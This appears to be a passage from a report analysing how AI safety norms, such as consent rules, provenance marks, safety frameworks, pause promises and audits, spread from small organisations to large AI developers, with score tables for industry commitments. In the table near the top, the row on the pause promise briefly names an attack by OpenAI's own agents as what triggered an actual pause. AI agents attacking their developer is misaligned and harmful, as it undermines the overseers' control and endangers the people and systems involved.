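| Consent for cloning | Synthesia and Respeecher, startups | Modest persistence (OpenAI) | At most 4 years to Microsoft, 7 to OpenAI | Performers' contracts and legal rights | Low |
| No sexual images of children or unwilling adults | Thorn and All Tech Is Human, non-profits | Practice, self-reported | Six signed on the first day | Criminal law | Low for children, higher for adults |
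| Provenance marks | WITNESS, a human rights group, and Truepic, a startup | Practice, uneven | 5 years from Truepic's founding to Microsoft, 8 to Google and Meta | Promises to the White House and EU law | Low for generators; platforms may lose engagement |
| Staged release | OpenAI, a lab of about 100 people | Practice (Anthropic's Mythos Preview) | 7 years | Fear of misuse | Delayed sales |
| Deployment code | Cohere and AI21 Labs, startups, with the larger OpenAI | Practice, in part | Praise on the first day; unclear for policies | Liability and control over customers | Low |
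| Safety frameworks | ARC Evals, a small non-profit, and Anthropic, a startup | Practice (OpenAI) | 3 months to OpenAI's policy, about 17 to Meta's | Government summits | Moderate |
| Promise to pause | ARC Evals and Anthropic | Persistence for two weeks (OpenAI) | Nearly 3 years to an actual pause | An attack by OpenAI's own agents | High |
| Independent audits | Researchers, then ARC Evals | Practice, in pilots | 6 years | The White House, after a series of incidents | Low so far, but exposes secrets |

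The small originator's example is not the strongest pressure in any row, although it probably mattered for OpenAI's framework. The burdensome rules have also fared worst. The one actual pause on this list lasted two weeks, while the rules that spread fastest either demanded little or let each company set its own terms.

### Cascades and hidden support

Safety frameworks spread without pressure at first and later under it, the opposite of women's suffrage. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote theirs in 2023, when governments had only asked for safety policies, while Amazon, Meta and Microsoft waited for the deadline they had agreed to in Seoul. In a cascade, more companies would have followed after that, but the number stayed at twelve. Provenance marks have a similar history. The standards group's founders acted voluntarily, and the other large developers joined after making promises to the White House.

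Finnemore and Sikkink also reported that norms spread best when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm and the chain of causes leading to that harm is short. The rule against sexual images of children fits this pattern. But twelve developers have published plans for catastrophes that have not happened, while only five promised the White House that they would work on preventing non-consensual sexual images of adults, which do obvious harm. The amount of business a company could lose explains this difference better. A company can choose its own thresholds in a catastrophe plan, but refusing to make nude images of strangers turns some users away.

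Their idea of a critical actor holds up better, both for platforms that strip provenance marks and for careless voice-cloning companies.

Sunstein's account requires that people inside the large companies privately favoured a rule before anyone acted. The best evidence for this is the July 2026 statement on pacing AI development, which many staff at the leading developers signed. Demis Hassabis also joined Sam Altman and Elon Musk in supporting Dario Amodei's September call for a slower pace, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). This looks like private support becoming public. However, the people who spoke up worked at the leading developers themselves, so they did not need a small firm's example.

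The account is less accurate about how norms decay. It predicts that other companies would drop their promises to pause after Anthropic withdrew its own, but OpenAI paused some of its training six months later. The prediction assumes that the first company to quit escapes much of the criticism, and Anthropic did not, so this case does not properly test it.

### Coercion, imitation and professional standards

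Of DiMaggio and Powell's three pressures, coercion best explains when large developers acted. Frameworks multiplied around a government deadline, xAI restricted Grok as regulators opened investigations, and six companies accepted dates set by the White House for hiring auditors. Coercion explains much less about what the rules contain. The British government and California asked for a kind of document that ARC Evals had designed. Nobody seems to have ordered Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview, or OpenAI and Microsoft to record a speaker's consent.

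Imitation is easiest to see in the wording of documents. Microsoft, for example, uses the same risk levels as OpenAI. But companies mostly copied their partners and equals. The clearest case of a dominant developer borrowing from a much smaller organisation is OpenAI, which acknowledges that it drew on ARC Evals.

Professional standards played a part in staged release, which some of GPT-2's developers took with them from OpenAI to Anthropic. They explain audits less convincingly. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026), a pilot study of ten AI alignment papers, found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its own central claim. With only ten papers, the true share that cite such checks could be as high as 28%. Still, researchers whose own claims are seldom checked are unlikely to have been the main force behind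 audits of their employers.

### Fringe firms, gatekeepers and thresholds

In American radio, the leading broadcasters copied fringe players because competition pushed them to. Startups often moved first in AI too, but this doesn't support the theory, because the eight cases were chosen for that reason. No dominant developer is known to have adopted a safety rule because it was losing customers to a startup that had one. Competition sometimes encouraged fewer restrictions, as when xAI sold Grok as less restricted than its competitors.

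The gatekeeper theory fits more of the cases. The Partnership on AI brought startups' ideas about consent to OpenAI and Microsoft, and the British and South Korean governments took frameworks from three developers to the rest of the industry. But support from a well-known body was not always enough. Centres at Stanford and Georgetown praised the 2022 deployment code, but their praise had little visible effect on anyone's policies. The Future of Life Institute's open letter did not lead to a pause either. Gatekeepers that could threaten legislation were much more successful at spreading norms, which makes this theory hard to distinguish from coercion.

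Gatekeepers also tend to weaken what they pass on, as the Partnership did with consent and the White House did with audits.

Granovetter's threshold model is the hardest to judge, because nobody can observe a company's threshold before it acts. Adoption may have stopped at twelve frameworks because the remaining companies all needed to see more than twelve before adopting one, or because they simply didn't want one. The model more clearly implies that Anthropic's withdrawal should be especially dangerous to the norm, because Anthropic was an early adopter. The norm hasn't collapsed in the nine months since, but California and the EU now require frameworks by law, so companies have reasons to keep them regardless of how many others do.

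### Sixteen companies and the White House commitments

Eight cases are weak evidence of what a typical company does after it signs a commitment. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies that had signed the 2023 commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models. A company earned a point if its own public documents through the end of 2024 showed that it had kept the promise.

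The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The companies had signed in three rounds, and the scores in the study's table give these means:

| Group | Companies | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| First round, July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
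| First round without Inflection | 6 | 74.4% |
| Second round, September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| Apple, July 2024 | 1 | 13.3% |

Signing early does not seem to explain why first-round companies scored an average of 24 points higher than second-round companies. Inflection, a startup, signed in the first round and scored 37%, below the second-round average. The other six first-round companies are all members of the Forum. One startup is weak evidence, especially since most of Inflection's staff left for Microsoft in early 2024.

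The results suggest that large developers led the norm. The July text covered models more powerful than any then available, and listed GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 among the available ones. The September text instead covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best model, so that it applied to companies further behind. The leaders had therefore signed a promise about products like theirs, and smaller developers then signed nearly the same promise. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, a high score may be weak evidence that the promise changed anything.

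The method may also overrate companies with more staff, because someone has to write the model documentation, safety reports and progress pages that earn points. A startup that tests its models carefully but has no time to describe the tests gets no points for them. Only five companies earned the point for reporting safety evaluations, and all five belong to the Forum. The Forum also publishes technical reports meant partly to help companies keep such commitments.

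Members earned a point for belonging to the Forum, because it is a place to share information about risks. This only slightly affects the gap between members and the rest, which falls from about 34 points to 30 without the two indicators on sharing information with other companies.

But staff numbers cannot be the whole explanation. IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce, all huge companies, scored between 50% and 53%, while Anthropic, with far fewer employees, scored 80%. Being a leading developer of AI models mattered more than being a large company. Some of the scoring also favoured small firms. Companies that made no images or audio automatically got full marks for watermarking, which probably accounts for four of Cohere's 13 points.

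### Small and large developers in the Transparency Index

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives large developers less credit. The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, though the researchers had made several questions harder. IBM came first with 95. Small developers were at both ends of the ranking. Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell to businesses, came second and third. The image company Midjourney tied with xAI for last place at 14, and Mistral was also near the bottom.

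The five Forum members in the index all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little reason to seek a high one. They also found that Amazon's and Google's disclosures closely resembled each other, as did Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Anthropic disclosed all but two of the items that OpenAI did, and others besides. These similarities are consistent with imitation among leaders, but the leaders were not imitating AI21 or Writer, whose higher scores had been public since the 2024 edition.
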